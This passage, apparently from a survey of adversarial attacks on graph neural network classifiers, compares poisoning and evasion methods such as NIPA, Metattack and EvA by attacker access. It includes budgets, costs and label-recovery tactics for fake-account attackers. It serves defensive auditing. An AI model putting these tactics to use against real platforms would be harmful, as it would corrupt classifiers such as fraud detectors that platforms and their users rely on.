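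The team should also repeat the audit with the attacker limited to realistic permissions. An attack that can change any link shows how vulnerable the model is, but it may greatly overstate the threat from someone who controls a few accounts. If the restricted attack does little harm, protecting the database that stores the links may be more useful than adding a new defence to the model.

### An outsider who can only create accounts

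NIPA is the closest match for an outsider who wants to poison a model through new accounts, but Sun and colleagues assume that this outsider has the whole graph and the training labels, and can choose the fake nodes' labels. An outsider might be able to choose labels if users state their own interests or occupation and the platform trains on those statements, but not if fraud investigators assign the labels.

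An attacker who can't control labels could still use fake accounts to affect training by changing the graph around labelled users. Sun and colleagues didn't test unlabelled fake nodes, or fake nodes that stay in the graph at test time. On a real platform, fake accounts would stay until the platform detected them, so a real attack could be weaker or stronger than the published one.

The number of fake accounts looks small because the benchmark graphs are small. On Citeseer, NIPA lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 70.1% with 1% fake nodes, which is 21 accounts and about 75 links. On PubMed, 197 accounts and about 890 links lowered it from 85.6% to 82.4%. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% would be a million accounts. It is unknown whether a much smaller share would be enough on a graph that large.

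An outsider with the data that NIPA needs might do better with a meta-gradient attack limited to the new accounts. If the attacker adds 28 accounts to Cora-ML and keeps the original average degree, they can add about 160 links. A greedy attack would need about 160 training runs to choose them, whereas NIPA would need 160,000 for 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 new accounts on Ogbn-Arxiv, the gradient would cover 170 million pairs and take up 0.7 GB of memory, compared with 115 GB for the full matrix. The attacker would still have to store the training history, and nobody appears to have compared this attack with NIPA.

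Buying existing accounts is another option. *EvA* reports an experiment on Ogbn-Arxiv in which the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes and targeted 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered accuracy to 59.3% and PRBCD lowered it to 64.9%. With a 5% budget, they lowered it to 53.9% and 54.7%, so the advantage of EvA's genetic search nearly disappeared. Both methods were used for evasion, and the attacker had access to the model.

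For an outsider who can query the model but has no training labels, evasion is more realistic than poisoning. The attack by Lan and Yuan needs only one fake node per target, but it works only if the platform returns class scores and includes new accounts in its predictions before retraining. Once the platform retrains, the fake account becomes part of the training data, but the attack wasn't designed for that and its effect could disappear.

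### A contributor who sees the graph but not the labels

A company might train a classifier on a public citation database. Someone who edits the database can see every paper and link and can add or remove citations, but can't see the company's labels or predictions. The random-walk attack by Ma and colleagues needs neither labels nor predictions, but it changes node features at test time.

BBGA is the most direct choice for poisoning, although on Cora it did only slightly more damage than random additions. A structural rule such as Structack's would need less computation and no training.

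The contributor could instead try to recover the labels by reading titles and abstracts, since Cora's classes are research topics that an informed reader can often guess from them. Labelling 20 papers in each of the seven classes would take a little over two hours at one minute per paper. The contributor could then train a surrogate on these labels and run Metattack.

This would probably work less well than Metattack's published results suggest, even if every guessed label were correct. The contributor doesn't know which papers the company has labelled, and Metattack lost most of its effect when Zhan and Pei trained the victim on a different set of nodes from the one used to compute the attack. The contributor could label more papers and, like BBGA, choose flips that look harmful for several training sets. That should make the attack less dependent on guessing the training set correctly,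 but it would also lose some of Metattack's strength.

Reading helps the contributor guess the labels only when they describe something public. If the company were predicting which authors would later commit fraud, the contributor could not guess the labels this way and would have to rely on clusters or the graph's structure.
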